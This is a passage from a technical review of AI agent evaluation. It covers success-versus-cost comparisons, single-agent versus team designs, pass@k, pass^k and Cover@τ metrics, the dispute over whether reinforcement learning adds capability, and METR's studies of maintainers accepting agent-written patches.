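In the studies above, an instruction file changed an agent's cost by about a fifth. A different scaffold can change it more than fifty-fold, and a leaderboard that reports only success doesn't show the difference. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that three well-known elaborate scaffolds did no better on a programming benchmark than a language model called up to five times in a row.

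### Six designs on HumanEval

The benchmark was HumanEval. Each of its 164 exercises came with a few example tests that an agent could run, and separate tests graded the final code. The three elaborate designs differ in what they do when the code fails a test. LDB debugs it, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores several alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three simple designs:

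- **Retry.** The software calls the same model up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests.
- **Warming.** This works like retry, but later calls use a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- **Escalation.** A cheap model, Llama-3 8B, tries first. After each failure the software moves to a more expensive model, ending with GPT-4.

The table gives the average of five runs, at April 2024 prices. All the designs except escalation used GPT-4 throughout.

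| Design | Exercises solved | Cost of all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| One call to GPT-4 | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LDB led warming by less than one exercise and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer exercises. Escalation solved fewer exercises than a single call to GPT-4 because the cheap models sometimes wrote code that passed the example tests but failed the grading tests.

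Papers that introduced elaborate designs attributed their gains to planning, reflection or debugging. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this was premature, because they knew of no such paper that had tested its design against retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. But they accept that reflection or debugging might help with harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

### The Pareto frontier

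Agent designs can be compared on success and cost without combining the two into one number. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates. LATS is not on the frontier, because warming is cheaper and more accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues also allow mixtures of designs, which removes more designs from the frontier. A single call to GPT-4 is cheaper than warming and more accurate than escalation, so neither dominates it. But a developer could send a random 76% of the exercises to warming and the rest to escalation. This would cost about $1.93, the same as GPT-4 alone, and solve about 91.2% of the exercises instead of 89.6%. A graph of the frontier therefore has straight lines between neighbouring designs, and any design below a line is less accurate than a mixture that costs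 the same.

### Nine benchmarks and newer models

HumanEval is easy by current standards, and GPT-4 is an old model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison of success and cost to nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and the tasks include web navigation, software repair, scientific work and customer service.

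The most expensive model tested was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on the frontier for seven. It could still be a poor agent for some of those seven, because the frontier starts from the option of using no agent, which has no success and no cost. The model with the most success per dollar is therefore always on the frontier, however often it fails.

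The study also compared the same model and scaffold at lower and higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the count includes ties. If effort made no difference, accuracy would probably still fall in about half of the comparisons and tie in a few more, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence that more reasoning reduces accuracy. It is better evidence that developers can't assume the extra tokens will be worth their cost.

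Task-specific scaffolds tended to improve accuracy. On a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers, a specialized scaffold was more accurate than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 model comparisons, and on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On these tasks, ranking by accuracy and ranking by cost would usually favour different scaffolds.

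### One agent or several

Many elaborate designs divide the work among several agents. A team usually generates more text than one agent, so a fair test of whether dividing the work helps has to limit both to the same amount of text.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent and each team had the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, agents work on successive steps. In the debate team, two agents answer and criticize each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

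| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent leads clearly at 1,000 tokens and is almost level with debate and the ensemble at 10,000. Debate leads by 8 points at 100 tokens, mostly because of the two Gemini models, where its lead averages about 14 points, compared with about 2 on the two open-weight models. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's token limits were unreliable and could inflate the apparent benefit of a team, so debate's lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence in its favor.

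The ensemble is a form of repeated simple calls, yet it does worst at 1,000 tokens. Each of its agents gets only a share of the budget, and the judge has no tests to run. On HumanEval, the software used the example tests to choose which attempt to keep. Without such a check, a correct answer among several attempts helps only if the judge can recognize it.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let C be everything the single agent can read, M the messages that team members pass on, and Y the correct answer. If the team produces M from C alone, M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

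I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures the information that one quantity carries about another. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible use of M. But real models don't use a long or confusing text perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't apply if team members use tools to find information that the single agent lacks.

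On customer-service tasks, a team of three agents did much worse than a single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared the standard tau2-bench agent with a team in which one agent planned and spoke to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on policy. The team could write up to four times the single agent's 75th-percentile token count per conversation. Its success rate was lower in 12 of 13 combinations of model and domain, and statistically tied in the other. The weighted average difference was −28 points, with a 95% interval from −44 to −12.

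Part of this loss came from the token limit, which cut off as many as 68% of the team's conversations in some combinations. So Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations in which the single agent had done worst. At best, the team then matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team also had a design fault. The planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out as written only about a quarter of its orders to change data. The result is strong evidence against this team, but much weaker evidence against a team whose members share the tool descriptions.

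Yang and Shi wanted to test a rule from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that a team of agents helps when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks. The single agent was clearly below that level in only two of their combinations, and the team lost by 13 and 22 points in those. The earlier study checked its rule on just 20 tasks from each of two software benchmarks, so neither study settles where teams begin to help.

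Comparisons at equal token budgets also leave out the main practical advantage of a team, that its members can work at the same time. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control groups of robot arms, a single agent and three kinds of team based on GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 27 to 29 tasks. Within six hours, however, the teams had completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. The teams used more tokens. The ranking therefore depends on whether agents are scored on total tasks completed, tasks completed within six hours, or tokens used.

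An elaborate design can cost less than a simpler one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require research and tool use. The cheapest combination was Gemini 3.1 Pro with a scaffold that makes a plan in one step and carries it out in another. This combination was also the most accurate on the harder questions.

### The price at which the choice changes

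A simple utility formula gives the value of a completed task at which a user should switch from a cheaper agent to a more successful one:

utility = success rate − λ × cost per task.

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of success that the user would give up to save a dollar, so 1/λ is the value of a completed task in dollars. Let agent A have success rate s₁ and cost c₁, and let agent B have s₂ and c₂. Their utilities are equal when

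s₁ − λc₁ = s₂ − λc₂.

Moving the success rates to one side and the costs to the other gives the switching point:

λ* = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ (c₁ − c₂).

Suppose that agent A completes 80% of tasks at $2.00 per task and agent B completes 74% at $0.50. The two score equally when λ is 0.06 ÷ 1.50 = 0.04 per dollar, which corresponds to a value of $25 per completed task. If a completed task is worth $50, λ is 0.02 and A scores higher, 0.76 to 0.73. If it is worth $10, λ is 0.1 and B scores higher, 0.69 to 0.60.

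By this formula, warming becomes a better choice than escalation on HumanEval once a solved exercise is worth more than about 16 cents, which almost any programmer would pay. LDB becomes a better choice than warming only above about $24 per solved exercise, and that assumes its lead of 0.1 points is real. LATS is not worth choosing over warming at any value of a solved exercise.

Huang applied the same formula to four tau2-bench agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest utility when cost doesn't matter, and o4-mini overtakes it at λ = 0.0514 per dollar. Claude is therefore the better choice only if a completed task is worth more than about $19.50. That estimate depends on a small difference in success, and none of the six pairwise differences between the four agents passed Huang's test. If the two agents succeed equally often, o4-mini is the better choice at any positive λ.

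### Equal success at very different costs

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) provide newer examples in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, using customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep records of customers and sales. They tested 16 models in the same scaffold on 555 tasks. A run succeeded only if it passed all of the task's checks, such as taking the right actions, leaving the right final records and making no forbidden changes.

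| Model | Tasks completed | Cost of all 555 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.60% | $16.12 | $0.035 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.70% | $191.00 | $0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.26% | $72.41 | $0.161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.26% | $92.62 | $0.205 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.26% | $106.95 | $0.237 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.72% | $4.77 | $0.011 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.10% | $61.50 | $0.140 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79.10% | $5.86 | $0.013 |
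| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.32% | $2.14 | $0.006 |

Two groups of models tie exactly on success. In the larger group, the most expensive model costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. In the other group, which has two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs more than ten times as much as GPT-5.4 Nano. The exact ties are partly luck, since GPT-5.5 averaged 82.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 80.3% over three rounds of the benchmark.

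Among the 13 models with known prices, Claude Opus 5 has the highest cost per success, 69 times that of GPT-4.1 Nano, which has the lowest. Ranking by cost per success would put GPT-4.1 Nano first, although it fails more than a third of the tasks and its success rate is 18 points below that of Opus 5. Opus 5 completed 102 more tasks for an extra $188.86, or $1.85 per additional success. A company that gains more than $1.85 from each completed task should therefore prefer Opus 5 to GPT-4.1 Nano.

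Neither is a good choice if Gemini 3.8 Flash is available, since that model did better than Opus 5 for less than a tenth of the cost. Only three of the 13 priced models are on the Pareto frontier: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Moving from Luna to Flash costs about 71 cents per additional success.

### Changing prices and purchased accuracy

One objection to cost-controlled comparison is that prices change too fast to be a useful measure of an agent. The price of OpenAI's o3 model has fallen by 80% since its release, and the price that Banerjee and colleagues used for Gemini 3.8 Flash is introductory and ends on December 31, 2026. Price cuts can also change which agent is the better choice, even when both agents behave as before. If both agents in the earlier example became 80% cheaper, the switching value would fall from $25 to $5 per completed task. If only agent A did,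 it would cost $0.40 and dominate agent B.

The way a benchmark presents its tasks can also distort cost comparisons. *AI Agents That Matter* gives the example of NovelQA, which tests models on questions about novels. A model can process the whole novel, or a search program can first retrieve the relevant passages. The two methods are about equally accurate, but retrieval costs half as much when all the questions about a novel are presented together, as they are in NovelQA. When a user asks the questions one at a time, a model without retrieval has to process the whole novel again for each question, and retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much.

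Kapoor and colleagues accept part of the objection. They recommend that researchers studying model capabilities control for computing effort rather than dollar cost. For a company choosing an agent, though, today's price is what matters. They suggest publishing the number of input and output tokens along with the cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. Token counts can't replace prices, because the price per token varies widely between models. In the leaderboard study, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens, but only one when they measured dollars.

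The second part of the objection is that capability and economy are separate questions, so a researcher interested only in capability can ignore cost. This is true if the researcher asks only whether a system can solve a problem at any cost. But to credit a new design with the solution, the researcher has to show that the same spending on plain retries would not have found it, because extra attempts alone can raise accuracy. On HumanEval, retrying raised GPT-4's score from 89.6% to 92.0%. AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, went from almost no correct solutions to more than 15% with 1,000 retries and more than 30% with a million.

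## Reinforcement learning judged by one attempt, many attempts and every attempt

AlphaCode's score with a million retries counts a problem as solved if any attempt works, but a bank that lets an agent transfer money needs every attempt to work. The choice between these rules matters especially for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and rewarded attempts become more likely. In one 2026 experiment, this training lowered an agent's success rate on a single attempt at a set of search questions from 36.3% to 33.5%, but raised the number it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100.

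### Counting successes over repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent n times on a task, and c of the runs succeed. For that task, the estimates of pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k) are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals 0 if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both formulas give c ÷ n, the ordinary success rate. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench for work such as customer service, where an agent should handle the same request correctly however the conversation goes.

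The formulas work by counting groups of runs. If 2 of 4 runs succeed, there are six ways to pick two runs. One pair contains two successes, one contains two failures, and four contain one of each. The estimate of pass^2 is the share of pairs with two successes, 1/6, and the estimate of pass@2 is the share with at least one, 5/6. Squaring the observed success rate is simpler but overestimates pass^2 on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the true pass^2 is 0.25. The squared rate from four runs averages 0.31, while the counting formula averages 0.25.

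Each of the n runs has to be a separate, complete attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the number of software tests as n instead can give high scores to programs that don't work. An agent whose only submission passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one whose only submission passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000.

### Two agents that trade places

Two hypothetical agents illustrate how far the metrics can diverge. Agent X succeeds half the time on every task, while agent Y always succeeds on 40% of the tasks and never on the rest.

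| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| pass@4 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| pass^2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| pass^4 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

X fails four times in a row with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so its pass@4 is 0.94. It succeeds four times in a row with the same probability. Y's score is the same however many attempts it makes. X leads on a single attempt, and by much more when only one of four attempts needs to succeed, but Y leads when two or more attempts must all succeed.

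X is equally likely to succeed on every task, so it has the highest pass@4 and the lowest pass^4 possible for an agent with a pass@1 of 0.50. An agent that always solved one half of the tasks and never solved the other half would also have a pass@1 of 0.50, but its pass^4 would be 0.50 instead of 0.06. Readers therefore cannot work out pass@4 or pass^4 from a leaderboard that publishes only the average success rate.

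Real agents can also change rank when the metric changes. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks, which involved operating office services or advising a simulated client. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 on pass@3 by 82.9% to 78.4%, or 165 tasks to 156. GPT-5.4 led on pass^3 by 60.3% to 57.8%, or 120 tasks to 115. Both metrics use the same runs, so the scoring rule alone reversed their order. But neither lead is much larger than one standard error, so the order might differ on new tasks.

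Faulty tools can lower pass^k much more than pass@k. When Ye and colleagues gave each service call a 60% chance of failing or stalling, Claude Opus 4.6's pass@3 on the office tasks fell by about 4 points and its pass^3 by about 14. The agent could still complete most of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but it completed fewer of them in all three.

### Cover@τ and what pass@k averages

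Pass@k and pass^k both summarize how likely an agent is to succeed on each task. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, propose showing this information directly. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks on which the agent's chance of success is at least τ (tau). Agent X's Cover@τ is 100% for every τ up to 0.5 and 0% above that. Agent Y's is 40% for every τ above 0, so the two curves cross at 0.5.

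Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all the thresholds from 0 to 1. To see why, take a single task on which the agent succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = p.

The task counts toward Cover@τ whenever τ is no greater than p, so the integral adds up the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) over exactly the thresholds that the task meets. Averaging over tasks gives

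pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves toward low thresholds. At k = 4, 94% of it lies below 0.5, which is why X scores 0.94. At k = 64, 96% of it lies below 0.05, so pass@64 depends mostly on how many tasks the agent solves at least occasionally. Pass^k is also a weighted area under this curve, but its weight, kτ^(k−1), favours high thresholds.

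If one agent's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k and pass^k are also at least as high for every k. This is first-order stochastic dominance again, applied to chances of success instead of marks. But an agent can lead on pass@k for every k without leading on Cover@τ at every threshold. X beats Y on pass@k for every k, yet Y covers more tasks at every threshold above 0.5.

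Dragoi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested the trained models on calculus problems. One algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and rewards each attempt relative to the group's average. Another, KL-Cov, is designed to keep the model from settling on a narrow range of answers. The GRPO model scored higher on pass@1, with 59.7% to the KL-Cov model's 58.6%. But the GRPO model solved 48.7% of the problems on at least 80% of attempts, compared with 56.3% for the KL-Cov model.

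Estimating Cover@τ takes many runs per task. With only three, an agent with a 70% chance of success on each run has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding on all of them and appearing perfectly reliable.

### The 2025 dispute over mathematical reasoning

Pass@k became important in a debate about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, and the models had up to 32 billion parameters, small by current standards.

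The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls because the two metrics weight problems differently. A problem that a model solves on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@256 of 0.99. If training raises the success rate from 40% to 80% on many problems but lowers it almost to zero on a few of the 2% problems, pass@1 rises and pass@256 falls. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but that some rare solutions were lost. They suggested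 that training over several rounds of interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

The main reply was that base models had gained from lucky answers. In mathematics, a model can reason badly and still reach the right number, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with every attempt. Dragoi and colleagues give an extreme example, a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers among them. After 8,192 attempts, the base model had found the correct answer to every question.

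In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They used it to compare a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge checking the reasoning. The trained model scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

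They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share p of the attempts reason correctly, the average reward in a large group is pα + (1 − p)β. An attempt with correct reasoning earns α on average, which exceeds the group's average by

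α − [pα + (1 − p)β] = (1 − p)(α − β).

This is positive whenever some attempts contain bad reasoning, so GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning without checking it. But the argument doesn't show that training lets a model solve new problems, because if no sampled attempt contains correct reasoning, GRPO has none to reinforce.

Lucky answers probably account for part of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but they can't easily explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved and, leaving out one ambiguous case, found a sound solution for five of six. Wen and colleagues' result covers more attempts but relies on a judge with only 8 billion parameters, whose reliability they confirmed with manual checks.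 If that judge rejects sound reasoning because it is untidy, it will penalize the base model more, since base models often produce badly formatted answers.

### An agent that searches

The 2025 experiments tested models that answered without using tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the pattern also holds for agents. Its metric, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. Here, a round is one search of a collection of ten paragraphs. PASS@(k,T) is calculated in the same way as pass@k, with c counting the runs that succeed within T rounds.

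The second budget matters when one search depends on the result of another. For example, an agent may have to identify a film's director before it can search for the director's nationality. Running the agent again gives it another chance, but it can't use a name it found in an earlier run.

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for each exactly correct answer, and the other by imitation of one worked example per question. The test had 100 problems of each of three types: mathematics without a search tool, comparisons that needed two independent searches, and questions that needed two sequential searches. Each agent attempted each problem 64 times. The table gives results with no search for mathematics and up to five searches for the other questions.

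| Problems | Attempts | Base | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 42.5% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| Independent searches | 1 | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| Independent searches | 64 | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| Sequential searches | 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Sequential searches | 64 | 77% | 81% | 73% |

On the sequential questions, the base agent scored higher than the reinforcement-trained agent with one attempt. Their scores were almost equal with four attempts, and the trained agent was 4 points ahead with 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where training improved scores with one attempt and lowered them with many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new capabilities on such tasks.

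Imitation lowered both pass@1 and coverage (the number of problems solved at least once) on the sequential questions and raised both on the comparisons. Neither set shows a trade-off between the two metrics, but pooling the sets would suggest one, because average pass@1 rises from about 27% to 34% while coverage falls from 159 problems to 158.

### Five gains against one loss

The 4-point gain in coverage rests on six problems. The reinforcement-trained agent solved five sequential questions that the base agent never solved, and the base agent solved one that the trained agent never solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would have a probability of

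2 × (6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

So the experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's coverage. The difference between the two trained agents is better supported. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, and missed one that the imitation-trained agent solved, which gives a p-value of 2 × (10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.02. Correcting for the three possible pairs of agents raises this to about 0.06. The imitation-trained agent solved three questions that the base agent missed and missed seven that the base agent solved, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

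The mathematics results are another reason to be cautious about the net gain of four on the sequential questions. Zhai and colleagues treat mathematics as a control, where they expected no effect, and the imitation-trained agent's training included no mathematics. Yet that agent solved every mathematics problem the base agent solved and five more, a change of about the same size.

Zhai and colleagues argue that their result isn't due to sampling noise, because the simulated intervals for the numbers of gains and losses stay above zero. This is a weak test, because neither count can be negative. The overlap between the intervals, 2 to 8 gains and 1 to 5 losses, is more relevant. The simulation also redraws each agent's runs from its observed success rate, so a problem that an agent never solved stays unsolved in every simulation. It uses the same 100 questions throughout, so it can't show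 how the agents would compare on others.

Even a firm result at 64 attempts wouldn't prove that the base agent could never solve a problem. An agent with a 4.6% chance of success would still fail 64 times in a row about 5% of the time. If training raised that chance to 20%, the agent would probably appear to have gained a new capability. This fits Zhai and colleagues' explanation that reinforcement made useful strategies more likely without adding many new ones. In 64 runs, the reinforcement-trained agent used an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40.1 for the base agent and 14.7 for the imitation-trained one. On the five questions that the reinforcement-trained agent gained, the base agent had usually found the linking name but failed to use it properly in the next search.

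The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement, even though both trained agents saw the same questions. Reinforcement training took about 55 hours and imitation training about 12 minutes, and the imitation examples followed a fixed template. The study also tested only one small base model at one sampling temperature. The final reinforcement-trained agent solved 81 sequential questions, but a copy saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78, which suggests that much of the gain depends on when training stopped.

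With a limit of one search per run, the base agent solved 67 of the 100 sequential questions at least once, so many of them don't strictly need two searches. On the comparison questions, raising the limit from two searches to five lowered the base agent's pass@1 from 31.6% to 18.6%. In theory, PASS@(k,T) can't fall as T rises, because an agent can leave the extra rounds unused, but an agent allowed more searches may keep searching when it should have answered.

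### More algorithms, and a limit on turns

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) gives broader evidence that reinforcement learning can help agents when they get many attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (not the Zhu team that assessed ten agent benchmarks) used the algorithms GRPO, GiGPO and PPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, writing programs with feedback from tests, calling software tools, and querying databases. They also checked some results on two other models and on computer terminal tasks.

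The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The smaller agent study also did not find the crossing that Yue and colleagues reported, so its result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model or algorithm. The base agents could still overtake the trained ones at much larger numbers of attempts, but few users would pay for so many.

The number of turns allowed in each run made more difference. The table shows pass@8 for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training.

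| Task (full limit) | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake (70 turns) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Tool calls (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Databases (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained agent led on every task with the full limit but trailed on every task with a quarter of it. With the smaller model at the short limit, it trailed on three tasks and tied on the fourth. Several of these deficits are too small to be meaningful, but the 11-point deficit in programming is large enough to matter. The programming tasks were still possible at the short limit, because an agent can submit a complete program in its first turn.

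Unlike the reversal between agents X and Y, this one isn't purely an effect of the scoring rule. The turn limit also changes the runs themselves, especially here, where the prompt told the agent how many turns remained.

The trained agents seem to have learned to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them, so they would need extra turns for repairs. Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent's action was better in 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those on the lake. After the researchers deliberately inserted an error, these shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

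The choice of algorithm affected how well the agents performed under a short turn limit. Agents trained with PPO and GiGPO kept a lead on the lake at a quarter of the turns but trailed in programming. Varying the turn limit during training helped more consistently. With this change, the 8-billion-parameter GRPO agent scored 45.5% in programming at the short limit, ahead of the base agent's 42.8%, and did no worse at the full limit. Developers can therefore reduce this weakness, which comes at least partly from always training with plenty of turns.

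### Choosing the number of attempts

Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can identify a successful attempt and failed attempts do no harm. A mathematician with a proof-checking program needs only one correct proof and can discard 63 bad ones if the computing is cheap enough. The metric is unsuitable for an agent that issues refunds, because the agent may pay the wrong customers in two failed attempts before the third succeeds.

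When each task gets one attempt, pass@1 gives the expected share of successes. A company that handles 1,000 different requests once each should expect about 500 successes from agent X and 400 from agent Y, if its requests resemble the test tasks. Jiang and colleagues point out that engineers normally run a coding agent once and need the result to work. The metric they propose, reliability@k, doesn't match that use when k is above 1, because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 fits their argument better.

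Pass^k is the better guide when the agent repeats a task and any failure is serious, as with a monthly payroll. The value of k should match the number of repetitions that matter. An agent with a 90% chance of paying everyone correctly each month has only a 28% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

Cover@τ helps a company decide which tasks to give an agent. Agent Y could take the 40% of tasks that it always completes, leaving the rest to employees, while X couldn't take any task without supervision. The company would first have to identify the tasks Y always completes, which takes many attempts when the threshold is high. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one task, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row.

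## What counts as success in software work: tests, maintainers and rule-breaking

Counting successes over many attempts is useful only if successes are identified correctly. Tests usually determine what counts as a success in software work, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about documentation, style and whether the next programmer will understand the code. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, has compared the two standards twice. In the larger study, from March 2026, maintainers' acceptance rates for agents' patches averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

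### Eighteen tasks and no usable patch

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests that the human programmers had written, and it passed all the tests for a task in 38% of runs (95% interval 19% to 57%).

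METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks. They judged that all 15 needed substantial further work before the project could accept them, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | 4 patches that passed | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
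| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults in code quality | 50% | 64% |

All 15 patches had at least three of these problems, so dropping any one requirement would not have made any of them acceptable. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

Four passing patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all such patches were acceptable, all four would be rejected one time in 16. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects. Because METR tested only one agent, the study can't show whether human review would change how agents rank.

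### Maintainers review 296 patches

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that agents based on five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. According to METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 seem to be failed patches that METR used as a check.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written a patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks.

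Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. To measure this inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a rate of 34% gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores don't need this correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

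Acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below test scores before the correction and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the corrected gap. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, which the correction raises to 33%.

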